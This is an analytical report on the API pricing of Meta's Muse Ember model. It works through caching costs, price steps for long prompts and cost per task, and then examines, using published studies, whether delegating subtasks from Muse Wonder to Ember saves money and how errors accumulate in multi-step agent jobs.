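Meta charges $0.10 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.004 per million of cached input and $0.50 per million of output. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026), these rates apply to requests of up to 200,000 input tokens.

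Ember has the same input and output prices as Luna and Haiku 5.5, although some reports said Meta had priced it lower. OpenAI introduced those prices with Luna in September (Willison, 2026). Anthropic matched them in October with Haiku 5.5, which costs a tenth as much as the previous Haiku, and Meta did the same with Ember in November.

The difference is in cached input, where Ember's rate is 60% lower than the $0.01 per million tokens that Luna and Haiku both charge. Luna and Haiku also charge for storing tokens in the cache. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $0.125 per million tokens for storing Haiku's input for five minutes and $0.20 for an hour, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists $0.125 for Luna. An agent rereads nearly all its input, so in practice its fresh input costs $0.125 per million tokens on either model. Ember's published prices don't include a storage fee, and Meta doesn't charge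 one for Spark, according to eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.2 pricing*.

The same text can also cost different amounts on models with identical token prices, because each company's models split text into tokens differently. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that a long prompt took about 1.25 times as many tokens on the new Haiku as on the old one. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison that includes Ember. For simplicity, the calculations below use the same number of tokens for every model, which is probably not quite right.

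### How caching works

A model does a large amount of computation on each token of a prompt. If a provider stores the results and a later prompt begins with the same tokens, it can skip that work up to the first token that differs. This works well for agents, because an agent's history normally grows only at the end.

A harness can easily break caching by accident. If it puts the current time at the top of its instructions, every prompt differs from the last one near the start, and the whole history is billed as fresh input at 25 times the cached price. Editing or shortening the early part of the history has the same effect on the next call.

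Cached tokens also expire. If a subagent on Haiku starts a test suite that runs for ten minutes, the five-minute cache will have expired by the time the results arrive. According to eesel AI, Meta's API caches tokens for Spark automatically and lets developers request longer storage. Ember presumably works the same way, but developers with slow tests should check the share of cached tokens on their first few bills.

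### A subtask of 30 calls

The cost of any job within the 200,000-token limit is:

```
cost = fresh input  × fresh price
     + cached input × cached price
     + output       × output price
```

Suppose Wonder gives Ember the subtask of finding and fixing a small bug in the online shop. The brief is short, but Ember's first prompt is 20,000 tokens long because it also contains the harness's instructions, the project's own instructions and a description of every tool. Anthropic's set of browser tools alone takes up about 6,600 tokens. Ember makes 30 calls and writes 300 tokens in each. Each call after the first adds 1,500 tokens of commands and results to the history.

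The fresh input is the first prompt plus 29 additions:

```
20,000 + 29 × 1,500 = 63,500 tokens
```

The cached input is everything Ember rereads. The second call rereads 20,000 tokens, the third 21,500, and so on up to 62,000 for the last:

```
29 × 20,000 + 1,500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 28) = 1,189,000 tokens
```

The output is 30 × 300, or 9,000 tokens. This is what those tokens cost at each model's rates, in cents:

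| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| Ember without caching | 12.53 | none | 0.45 | 13.0 |
| Luna or Haiku 5.5 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| Spark 1.3 | 7.94 | 17.84 | 3.83 | 29.6 |
| Wonder | 25.40 | 23.78 | 18.00 | 67.2 |

LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* lists Spark at $1.25 for fresh input, $0.15 for cached input and $4.25 for output. ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Wonder at $4, $0.20 and $20, respectively.

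Caching cuts Ember's bill by 88%. About 95% of the input is cached, but this cached input accounts for less than a third of the cost. If the cache expires just before the last call, Ember processes 62,000 tokens again at full price, which adds 0.6 cents, or 38% of the whole bill.

At the same token counts, Ember is 36% cheaper than Luna or Haiku. That saves less than a cent, which only matters to someone who runs the subtask many thousands of times.

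Cached input makes up a larger share of the cost as jobs get longer, because the amount of rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. If the same subtask took 100 calls, Ember would read 9.3 million cached tokens and the subtask would cost 6.9 cents, which is 4.4 times the cost for 3.3 times the calls. More than half of that would be for cached input. Artificial Analysis likewise found that cached input makes up most of the cost in its agentic tests.

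### Thinking, searching and one-off jobs

The 300 output tokens per call are enough for a short command and not much thinking. If Ember generates another 1,700 thinking tokens on each call, its output rises to 60,000 tokens and the subtask costs 4.1 cents, nearly three-quarters of it for output. That assumes the harness drops the thinking from the history. If it doesn't, later calls also include all the earlier thinking as input.

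Reasoning effort can greatly change the cost of a small request. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle at several effort settings. At low effort, the drawing cost 0.09 cents and took seven seconds. At max, it cost 3.4 cents, 36 times as much, and took over five minutes. Nearly all of the cost was for output, since the prompt was a single sentence. One drawing on a different model doesn't give a ratio for Ember, but it suggests that the effort setting can affect cost more than the choice between three models with the same list prices.

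Web searches can cost more than the tokens. Meta charges $2.50 per 1,000 searches on Spark, according to eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing*. If Ember's fee is the same, seven searches cost more than the tokens for the whole 30-call subtask. Anthropic and OpenAI charge $10 per 1,000, so on Haiku or Luna, three searches would cost more than the subtask's tokens. Search results also add input tokens.

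Ember's lower cached price doesn't save money on a job that takes one call. To extract the notice period from a 30,000-token supplier contract, a model reads the contract once and writes perhaps 300 tokens. This costs about 0.3 cents on Ember, and the same on Haiku or Luna if the developer doesn't pay to cache the contract.

If the results can wait, Haiku is cheaper than Ember. Anthropic takes 50% off input and output for batches, which are large sets of requests that it processes when it has capacity. OpenAI also lists half-price batch rates for Luna. Meta doesn't seem to have announced a batch discount for Ember. A company with 10,000 contracts to read overnight would pay about $32 for Ember and $16 for Haiku. Haiku scores only two points lower on long documents.

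### Prompts above 200,000 tokens

Ember's rates triple when a prompt is longer than 200,000 tokens, to $0.30 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.012 for cached input and $1.50 for output. EconoTimes reports that the higher rates apply to the entire request, so 199,000 tokens of fresh input cost 2.0 cents and 201,000 tokens cost 6.0 cents.

Unlike Ember, Spark was charged at the same rate for any prompt length, at least up to version 1.2. Ember's fresh input is 12.5 times cheaper than Spark's for short prompts, but only about four times cheaper for a prompt that fills the million-token window.

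Both rivals have a similar step, at different lengths:

| Model | Rates rise above | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 100,000 tokens | $0.50 | $0.05 | $2.50 |
| Ember | 200,000 tokens | $0.30 | $0.012 | $1.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 272,000 tokens | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.75 |

Haiku's price step comes earliest and is the steepest, with all its rates rising fivefold. Anthropic says cached tokens count toward the limit, so an agent can cross it without adding many tokens at once. Ember's limit probably works the same way, because tripling the cached rate would otherwise serve little purpose. The rule that Luna's higher price covers the full request comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, which describes the previous version.

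The invented subtask peaks at 63,500 tokens, well below all three limits. If it kept going at the same pace, it would cross Haiku's limit on the 55th call, Ember's on the 122nd and Luna's on the 170th. The table below shows what happens to the bill, including the storage fees for Luna and Haiku in the first three rows:

| Job | Ember | Luna | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 calls | $0.016 | $0.024 | $0.024 |
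| 100 calls | $0.069 | $0.129 | $0.436 |
| 150 calls | $0.194 | $0.248 | $1.033 |
| One 250,000-token prompt with a 2,000-token answer | $0.078 | $0.026 | $0.130 |

Ember is much cheaper than Haiku for long agent jobs, which is probably its biggest price advantage over either rival. But in the 150-call job, Ember's last 29 calls cost 10.3 cents, more than the first 121 combined. A developer can avoid most of that cost by having the harness summarise the history before it reaches 200,000 tokens, or by having Ember report its findings so that a new subagent can continue. Summarising breaks the cache once, but this adds little to the cost at this length.

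In the last row, by contrast, Luna costs a third as much as Ember for a single very long document, and the two have the same score on GDP.pdf, the long-document benchmark. Luna therefore looks like the better buy above 200,000 tokens, even though Meta advertises Ember for "long document parsing". Splitting the document into halves of 125,000 tokens brings Ember's cost down to Luna's, but a clause in one half may depend on a definition in the other.

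### The average bill for an Intelligence Index task

An invented subtask can show how the prices combine, but not how many tokens a model will use, which varies a great deal between models. The best public measurement is the cost per task on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis defines in *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* as a weighted average.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Index score | Cost per task |
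|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | xhigh | 34 | $0.12 |
| Muse Ember | max | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | max | 36 | $0.41 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | not given | 28 | $0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | max | 33 | $0.60 |
| Muse Wonder | max | 44 | $6.95 |

These figures are from Artificial Analysis. The average covers both single exam questions and office projects that can run for hundreds of turns, so it doesn't predict the cost of any particular subtask. At max effort, Ember's average is nearly nine times the cost of the 30-call example.

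Ember's total cost is about a third of Haiku's. Artificial Analysis attributes this to Ember's cheaper cached input and its shorter output, which is roughly a third as long as Haiku's. The shorter output is also why a developer can't see the saving in the price list.

Those two reasons don't fully explain the gap. If both models read the same amount, Haiku would cost 2.5 times as much as Ember for cached input, three times as much for output and 1.25 times as much for fresh input. Because cached input is the largest part of the bill, Haiku's total should be somewhat less than 2.75 times Ember's, but it is 3.0 times. Haiku may take more calls to finish a task, or keep its longer output in the history and reread it. Some of its prompts may also pass 100,000 tokens, where its prices rise fivefold. If those higher prices explain much of the rest of the gap, developers whose subtasks are short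 will save less by using Ember.

Wonder costs 51 times as much as Ember per task. Its token prices are 40 times Ember's for fresh input and output, and 50 times for cached input, so nearly all the difference comes from price, and Wonder can use at most about a quarter more tokens. This suggests that Ember doesn't make up for its lower ability by taking far more steps, which helps when estimating the cost of moving a step from Wonder to Ember. However, the index includes failed attempts, and giving up early also lowers a model's cost per task.

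### "More intelligence per dollar"

Meta claims that Ember provides "more intelligence per dollar" than Haiku or Luna "at any reasoning setting". The obvious way to test this is to divide each model's Intelligence Index score by its cost per task, using the figures in Meta's own chart:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost per task | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | high | 21.4 | $0.073 | 293 |
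| Muse Ember | xhigh | 33.9 | $0.116 | 292 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium | 24.6 | $0.092 | 267 |
| Muse Ember | max | 35.8 | $0.136 | 263 |
| GPT-6 Luna | xhigh | 23.3 | $0.104 | 224 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | high | 29.6 | $0.159 | 186 |
| GPT-6 Luna | max | 27.8 | $0.152 | 183 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | xhigh | 34.3 | $0.248 | 138 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | max | 36.2 | $0.411 | 88 |

Taken literally, the claim is false. Luna at high effort clearly beats Ember at max and ties with Ember at xhigh, since the difference between 293 and 292 is small enough to come from rounding the costs. Haiku at medium effort also narrowly beats Ember at max.

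Points per dollar isn't a very sensible measure because it favours weak, cheap models. A model that scored 5 at a cent a task would get 500 points per dollar, more than any model in the table. But a developer can't combine two answers from a model that scores 21 to get the work of a model that scores 42. Developers usually need a certain level of ability and want the cheapest way to get it.

On that basis, Ember looks very good. At xhigh, moving from Luna to Ember adds 10.6 points and costs 1.2 cents more per task. Going from xhigh to max adds 1.9 points for both Ember and Haiku, but it costs two cents more on Ember and 16 cents more on Haiku. Meta's more specific claims about Haiku's best score and Luna's settings also hold.

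None of this applies below 11 cents per task, where the chart has settings for both rivals but none for Ember. The chart doesn't include Ember's results at low effort, which would matter most to a team that wants to spend as little as possible on easy steps, such as sorting support mail.

The chart's notes describe Ember's costs both as estimates at "proposed pricing" and as costs at "list pricing". This inconsistency probably doesn't affect the figures, because Artificial Analysis published the same costs, rounded to the nearest cent, next to the final prices.

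### The cost frontier

Meta also claims that Ember is on the cost frontier, meaning no model scores higher for less money. Artificial Analysis's release-day data supports this at both max and xhigh effort.

Ember's place on the frontier means that it isn't a bad deal at its level of ability, but it doesn't make every other model a worse deal. When the nine settings in Meta's chart are compared only with one another, five are on the frontier: Luna at high effort, Haiku at medium and max, and both Ember settings. Haiku at max is included because it scores 0.4 points more than Ember, although it costs three times as much and the difference in score could be chance.

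Models don't usually stay on the frontier for long. In August, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* used costs from Artificial Analysis to estimate that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before. At that rate, the price halves roughly every two and a half months, so by late January a model with Ember's score might cost seven cents per task.

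It is unclear whether Ember has already lost its place. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026), a newsletter from 24 November, covers two newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and GLM 5.4. There seem to be no published comparisons of their cost per task with Ember's. Token prices were steady at first. EconoTimes found Ember level with both rivals on 10 November, and Anthropic still listed the same prices for Haiku on 13 November. For a developer choosing a model now, the current leaderboard is a better guide than the launch claim.

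### Spark's contributor tier

The cheapest alternative to Ember may be Spark, another Meta model. Meta has sold Spark in two tiers. Meta doesn't train on the data of customers on the standard tier. Customers on the *contributor tier* pay far less and let Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's replies.

LiteLLM lists Spark 1.3's contributor rates as $0.10 for fresh input, $0.002 for cached input and $0.20 for output. None of these is higher than Ember's rate, and the cached rate is half of Ember's. The 30-call subtask would cost 1.1 cents on Spark, a third less than on Ember, and Spark scores about a point higher on the Intelligence Index. Spark would become more expensive only if it used about 50% more tokens than Ember.

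Ember might not be on the frontier if the comparison included the contributor tier. The claim seems to rest on standard prices, which is fair because customers on the contributor tier also provide data.

Many subagent jobs involve data that is too sensitive to share for training. A subagent's prompts contain whatever the orchestrator and the tools send it. For the online shop, that means customers' emails, supplier contracts and the company's own code, which the shop may not have the right to share for training. A subagent that reads open-source code or government web pages gives away little.

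The tier also has a limit of 100 requests per minute, compared with 3,000 on the standard tier, and all of a team's API keys share it. Ten subagents that each make a call every six seconds will use the whole limit.

It isn't certain that developers can still sign up. LiteLLM noted in September that the offer had no end date, and ModelIndex.ai still listed it on 13 October, the day after Wonder's release. On 10 November, TrustList reported that Spark 1.3's standard prices were unchanged but didn't mention the contributor tier. Developers who are free to share their data can check by looking for `muse-spark-1.3-contributor` in the API's model list.

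## When delegation makes the whole job cheaper

Muse Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder, but splitting a job between them costs much more than a fiftieth of what Wonder would cost alone. Wonder still has to plan the job, write the briefs, read the reports and redo whatever Ember gets wrong. In published tests of similar pairs, some combinations cut costs by about a third to more than 90%, while others raised them. Nobody seems to have published such a test of Wonder and Ember.

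### The part of the bill that stays with Wonder

Suppose a job costs $10 when Wonder does all of it, and $3 of that is for planning. If Wonder still does the planning and Ember does the rest at a fiftieth of the price, the other $7 falls to 14 cents. The job then costs $3.14, about 31% of the original bill, and it would still cost $3 if Ember were free.

If planning makes up a share *f* of the all-Wonder bill, and the cheaper model does the rest at 1/*k* of the price, then:

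```
share of the original bill = f + (1 − f) / k
```

With *k* at 50, the job costs 12% of its undelegated price when planning's share is 10%, and 51% when it is 50%. Making Ember cheaper would hardly help. Halving its price would save another 7 cents on the $10 job, while cutting Wonder's planning by a tenth would save 30 cents.

The planning share varies a lot by type of work. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) paired models as planner and executor on five benchmarks and measured what each role spent. The executor typically spent 2.1 times as much as the planner on medical record lookups (a planning share of 32%), 4.3 times as much on fixing software bugs (19%) and 13.8 times as much on maths problems (7%). Wonder's share would probably be higher, because the planners in these tests only wrote one short plan, whereas Wonder also has to read the reports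 and decide what to do next.

Handing off a task adds its own costs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) divides the cost of a delegated task into five parts: the context the lead model reads, the specification it writes, its review of the result, its recovery from failures, and the worker model's usage. The first four are billed at the lead model's higher rate.

In the online shop example, Wonder has a 52,000-token history. To delegate the 30-call bug fix, it makes one call to write a 300-token brief and another to read a 200-token report and write a 300-token response. Those two calls cost about 3.5 cents, mostly for rereading the history. This is more than twice the 1.6 cents for Ember's work on the whole subtask, but far less than the 67 cents it would cost to have Wonder do it. If a step needs only one or two calls, having Wonder delegate it costs about as much as having Wonder do it.

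### The break-even success rate

Ember will sometimes fail. Suppose the harness always tries Ember first, checks the result and gives the subtask to Wonder if the check fails. Let *s* be the cost of Ember's attempt, *v* the cost of the check, *L* the cost of having Wonder do the subtask, and *p* the probability that Ember succeeds. The harness pays *s* and *v* every time but pays *L* only when Ember fails, so delegation saves money on average when:

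```
s + v + (1 − p)L < L
           s + v < pL
               p > (s + v) / L
```

Artificial Analysis's average costs are $0.14 for Ember and $6.95 for Wonder, so if checking is free, delegating to Ember breaks even when it succeeds only 2% of the time. If each check costs $1, the price of one minute from a reviewer paid $60 an hour, the threshold rises to about 16%.

Ten minutes of the same reviewer's time would cost more than Wonder's attempt, so delegation couldn't save money at any success rate. That assumes nobody would have reviewed Wonder's work. If the reviewer would spend ten minutes checking the work whichever model did it, both options include the cost of review, and the break-even success rate becomes (*s* + *v*)/(*L* + *v*), or 60%.

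A low threshold doesn't guarantee a large saving. Dividing the expected cost by *L* gives the bill as a share of Wonder's, which is (*s* + *v*)/*L* + (1 − *p*):

| Ember's success rate | Bill with a free check | Bill with a $1 check |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7% | 21% |
| 80% | 22% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 66% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% |
| 10% | 92% | 106% |

If Ember succeeds 80% of the time and checking its work is free, its attempts cost 2% of what Wonder would cost for the same work, and having Wonder redo the failures costs another 20%. If planning is again 30% of the job, the whole job costs about 45% of the original bill instead of 31%.

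The formula assumes that the check catches every failure. It leaves out the cost of mistakes that get through, which could exceed the cost of all the tokens. It also leaves out delay, even though a failed attempt makes the user wait for both models.

The most misleading assumption may be that index averages apply to real subtasks. Ember is more likely to succeed on easy subtasks, which Wonder would also do cheaply. When Ember fails, Wonder does the subtask anyway, so delegation saves money only on the subtasks Ember gets right, and *L* in the threshold should be Wonder's cost for those subtasks. If that cost is $1 instead of $6.95, the threshold is 14% with a free check. With a $1 check, it is 114%, so delegation can't save money.

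### Cheap readers and searchers

In Abrams's national parks test, the team of Fable and Sonnet was roughly 2.5 times cheaper and three times faster than Fable alone. Between 84% and 98% of the team's input tokens were billed at Sonnet's price, which was then a fifth of Fable's.

If the two runs did the same amount of work, as Abrams says they nearly did, a bill of 40% means about a quarter of the work, measured by cost, stayed at Fable's price. Workers at a fiftieth of Fable's price would have lowered the bill only to about 27%, because planning at Fable's price sets a minimum cost even in a job that is mostly reading.

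The result depends on how thorough the single agent has to be. Abrams told it to confirm every fact with two separate page fetches. Without that instruction, Fable read one source per fact and cost less than the team. A team saves money when the job requires the extra reading. Abrams expects a smaller gap on questions where the hard part is finding one obscure answer, and none on narrow questions with little to read.

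Anthropic had built a similar research system in 2025, with Claude Opus 4 leading Sonnet 4 workers, but it was meant to improve answers. Jiang and colleagues note that it did 90.2% better than a single agent. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

The best evidence that a mixed team can save money without losing quality is *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026). Gu and Lin, at the University of Waterloo, adapted Claude Code so that the main agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and its subagents ran on a small open model. Sol planned the work and wrote the final code, while the subagents searched the code, read files and ran tests. These are the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the small model, including its cost at a hosting company's prices:

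| Coding benchmark | Tasks | Solved by Sol alone | Solved by Sol with Qwen | Cost per task, Sol alone | Cost per task, Sol with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 46 | 46 | $0.24 | $0.14 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 75 | 63 | 63 | $0.62 | $0.27 |
| DeepSWE | 50 | 29 | 29 | $2.11 | $0.81 |

The team's bill was 57%, 43% and 38% of Sol's, respectively. Sol answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly both with and without Qwen, and with Qwen its own bill fell to 41% of what it was without. The identical scores are a little lucky, since a real difference of a few tasks could easily go undetected in samples of 50, but a large loss of quality seems unlikely.

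Delegation saved more on longer jobs. On coding tasks that took Sol fewer than 25 calls when working alone, delegation typically cut Sol's bill to about 60% of the original, but raised it on 11% of tasks. On tasks of more than 200 calls, delegation cut the bill to about a quarter and never raised it.

Delegation also increased the median DeepSWE task time from 25 minutes to 38, and short tasks took about twice as long. Much of the slowdown depends on the hardware that runs the small model, so Ember could be faster or slower on Meta's servers.

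### How the lead model delegates

Much of the saving in Gu and Lin's experiment came from a short instruction to the lead model. It told Sol to delegate investigation and testing but make the code changes itself, to ask for reports of at most 150 words, and to check any fact that a fix would depend on. It also told Sol not to maintain a task list. They ran DeepSWE with and without the instruction, using Qwen and the much smaller MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop:

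| Lead and subagents | Instruction | Solved, of 50 | Sol's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol with Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| Sol with Qwen | No | 28 | 55% |
| Sol with MiniCPM | No | 22 | 51% |
| Sol with Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| Sol with Qwen | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| Sol with MiniCPM | Yes | 30 | 34% |

The first row is the setup that the previous table calls "Sol alone". Claude Code starts subagents by default, and Sol used copies of itself as subagents on 98% of these tasks. The instruction alone cut the bill to 60% of the original without any cheap model, and switching to Qwen cut it by another 27 percentage points. A developer who adds Ember and a better instruction at the same time could easily attribute too much of the saving to Ember.

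Without the instruction, the team solved seven fewer tasks when it used MiniCPM, the weakest model. With the instruction, MiniCPM did as well as Qwen, even though Qwen on its own solved five of 30 DeepSWE tasks and MiniCPM solved none. A subagent that only has to find a function or report a failing test doesn't need to be able to fix the bug.

The experiment also shows that the planning floor can fall. Sol's subagents accounted for 53% of its bill, so replacing them with free ones should have left 47% of the original total. The actual bill was about 33% of the original because Sol's own turns per task also fell, from 84 to about 47. It ran fewer tests itself and stopped using calls for a task list and messages to its subagents.

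The saving was much smaller with Claude Opus 5.5 as the lead. Its bill fell to 69% of what it was without delegation, because Opus already planned before acting and needed only 18 turns per task when working alone. It mainly used the small models to learn about the code before editing it. With delegation, Opus solved 38 tasks on average instead of 34, although Gu and Lin don't claim that delegation improves results.

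### Letting the cheap model write the code

Jain had small models write the code, a job that Gu and Lin had kept for the lead model. Opus 5.5 specified each piece of code, a small open model on a laptop wrote it, and Opus reviewed the result. The costs below cover only Opus and exclude the cost of running the laptop.

In the first study, Opus working directly passed all 15 trials at 13.6 cents per success. With two methods of delegating to a version of Qwen3-Coder, it passed 12 and 14 trials, at 21.4 and 19.9 cents per success. In three of the five task types, every trial passed under the first delegation method, but Opus still cost 16% to 31% more than when it wrote the code itself, so failed attempts don't explain the difference. In the break-even formula, *v* alone was larger than *L*, so no success rate could have saved money.

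The second study, which tried 15 new tasks three times each, had worse results. Opus passed all 45 sessions at 15.3 cents per success. With Nemotron Cascade 2 as the worker, 12 sessions passed at $1.31 per success, 8.6 times as much. With another version of Qwen3-Coder, none passed.

Some of those failures came from the rules of the test. The worker had one attempt and two minutes, and the harness rejected any code that renamed a function's parameters. Jain later ran the hidden tests on 36 pieces of code that had been rejected only for dropping an underscore from a name, and 19 passed unchanged. Ember could do better if it had several attempts and a test it could run. But delegating a task that the expensive model can do for 15 cents can save very little.

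Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found a similar divide with larger jobs. They used ProgramBench, which has 200 tasks that ask agents to recreate a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but whose code they can't read. GPT-5.6 Sol led workers that ran on the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers varied which stage Sol delegated:

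- When Luna workers explored the program and planned before any coding, the team got 47.5% of the improvement of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of its extra cost.
- When Luna workers wrote the code, the team scored lower than Sol alone and cost more.
- When Luna workers tested the finished code, the score hardly changed.

Even the first team cost more than Sol alone, so it improved the result but didn't save money. The value of cheap planners also seems to depend on the task. On a smaller benchmark that supplied the file layout and empty functions, delegating the coding worked best. A detailed brief from Wonder might help Ember in a similar way. However, that benchmark has only 16 tasks, and the models were already close to the top score.

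A three-line fix with a test is far easier than recreating a program, so these results don't rule out giving Ember small edits. But they suggest that having it find code and run tests is a safer way to save money.

### Trying the cheap model on the whole task

In a *cascade*, a cheap model attempts the whole task and an expensive one takes over if the result fails a check. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, tested a cascade method called AutoMix, in which the cheap model checks its own work. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs are for a full test set of 40 or 50 tasks:

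| Benchmark | Flash alone | Pro alone | AutoMix cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 18.0% for $11.48 | 62.0% for $45.90 | 52.0% for $59.68 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 21.3% for $9.76 | 51.3% for $60.99 | 22.0% for $16.51 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 72.5% for $5.07 | 98.3% for $22.50 | 97.5% for $24.98 |

On SWE-bench, the cascade solved fewer tasks than Pro alone and cost 30% more. Flash cost a quarter as much as Pro, so by the break-even formula it had to solve more than 25% of the tasks for the cascade to save money, but it solved only 18%. Even with a free and perfect check, the cascade would have cost about $49.

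On τ²-bench, Flash easily passed the threshold, and a perfect check would have cut the cost to about $11. The cascade actually cost more than Pro alone, so it must have sent Pro many tasks that Flash had already done correctly. On Terminal-Bench it seems to have made the opposite mistake, accepting nearly all of Flash's failures. Ember is far cheaper relative to Wonder than Flash is relative to Pro, but a poor check could waste that advantage by redoing correct work or accepting failures.

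The same researchers got better results when Flash ran the job and consulted Pro at selected moments. A small program trained on earlier runs predicted when a consultation would be worth its cost. On SWE-bench, this setup solved 48.0% of tasks for $22.09. With nearly as many consultations at random moments, Flash solved only 28.0%. The setup reverses Meta's pairing, since the cheaper model runs the job and the more expensive one advises. It might suit a long, routine job with a few hard decisions, but Flash often didn't follow good advice, which was the main cause of 58% of the remaining failures.

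A cheap model can also prepare a task for a more expensive one. In *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model explored the code and wrote roughly a page of notes. A router then chose one of four larger models to make the fix. The system solved 159 of 266 tasks at $0.23 per solved task, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model, solved 158 at $1.27.

The router was unnecessary, because always giving the notes to the cheapest of the four larger models worked just as well. The notes may have slightly worsened the strongest model's results, though the sample was too small to be sure. A company considering Wonder with Ember should therefore also try having Ember write the notes and a mid-priced model such as Muse Spark make the fix. If that works, the company won't have to pay for Wonder's planning.

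### When a better plan doesn't help

Meta's pairing assumes that a good plan from Wonder will make up for Ember's weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues tested this idea with large and small models from the same family, which is perhaps the closest available match to Wonder and Ember. These are the results for Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Small model plans and executes | Large model plans, small model executes | Large model plans and executes |
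|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 60.0% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| Software bugs | 28.2% | 40.3% | 47.6% |
| Financial documents | 28.7% | 20.0% | 57.3% |

A better plan helped a lot on medical records, where the main difficulty was choosing the right request to send. It didn't help at all on financial documents, because the small model still had to find the evidence and work out the answer. Similarly, if Ember misses a clause in a supplier contract, a better plan from Wonder may not help Ember find it.

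Some pairs did worse than either model alone. On software bugs, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.4% by itself and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 68.0%, but with Opus planning and GLM executing, the pair scored 32.0%. Other pairs worked well. On maths problems, Opus planning and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen executing scored 80.6% at $0.11 per task, while Opus alone scored 80.2% at $1.28. The models' separate scores wouldn't have predicted both results, so index scores for Wonder and Ember aren't enough to show how well the two work together.

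Splitting a job also adds cost, even when the models are equally capable. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner and executor that both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The split raised the success rate from 72.7% to 74.8% but cost 43% more. Ember's low price could easily offset that extra cost, as long as most of the extra tokens are Ember's and not Wonder's.

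A model's readiness to delegate doesn't show that delegation is useful. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started subagents on 89% of its tasks, more than any other model, but it scored slightly lower in the harness where it did so than without that harness. If Wonder delegates often in Muse Code, that alone won't show that it is saving money.

### What the saving might be for Wonder and Ember

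Neither Meta nor anyone else seems to have published a test comparing Wonder leading Ember with Wonder alone on the same jobs, so any figure for the pair's saving is an inference.

Gu and Lin's DeepSWE results allow a rough estimate of how much delegating from Wonder to Ember would save. *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* lists Wonder at exactly twice the prices that Gu and Lin used for Sol, for fresh input, cached input and output. Ember's cached input costs almost the same as Qwen's did, its fresh input about 2.6 times as much, and its output 60% less. If Wonder and Ember used as many tokens as Sol and Qwen did, Wonder alone would cost $4.22 per task, and Wonder with Ember would cost between $1.45 and $1.67, or 34% to 40% as much.

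That estimate depends heavily on how Wonder works. If it plans first and takes few turns, as Opus 5.5 did, the pair might cost around 70% as much as Wonder alone. On short jobs there could be no saving.

A company could test whether delegation saves money by running the same jobs in three ways: Wonder with its default settings, Wonder leading copies of itself under an instruction like Gu and Lin's, and Wonder leading Ember under the same instruction. Comparing the last two would separate Ember's effect from the instruction's. For each setup, the company would divide the total bill, including failed attempts, by the number of jobs that pass an independent check. At the estimated prices, running 50 tasks as long as DeepSWE's in all three ways would cost about $400.

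## How delegated work goes wrong and how it is checked

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will probably fail somewhere in a 100-step job. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

### How small errors add up

The odds of a flawless job fall quickly as the steps multiply:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
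|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Steps in a real pipeline often aren't independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Wonder's brief defines "notice period" wrongly, and Ember applies that definition to 100 supplier contracts. The online shop then gets 100 correct records 99% of the time and 100 wrong ones 1% of the time. The average is still one error per hundred records, but the errors all occur in the same batch.

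Having copies of Ember check one another helps less when they make the same mistakes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making agents more reliable through redundancy and consensus. If three copies of Ember are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. If they all make mistakes on the same contracts, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and the shop still pays for three copies.

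Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had teams of open models debate 7,300 questions and coding tasks, and studied 3,211 of the debates that ended in a wrong answer. Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Teams built from a single model had more trouble recovering from mistakes, perhaps because their agents shared blind spots. Access to a search tool helped far more than adding agents, cutting the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

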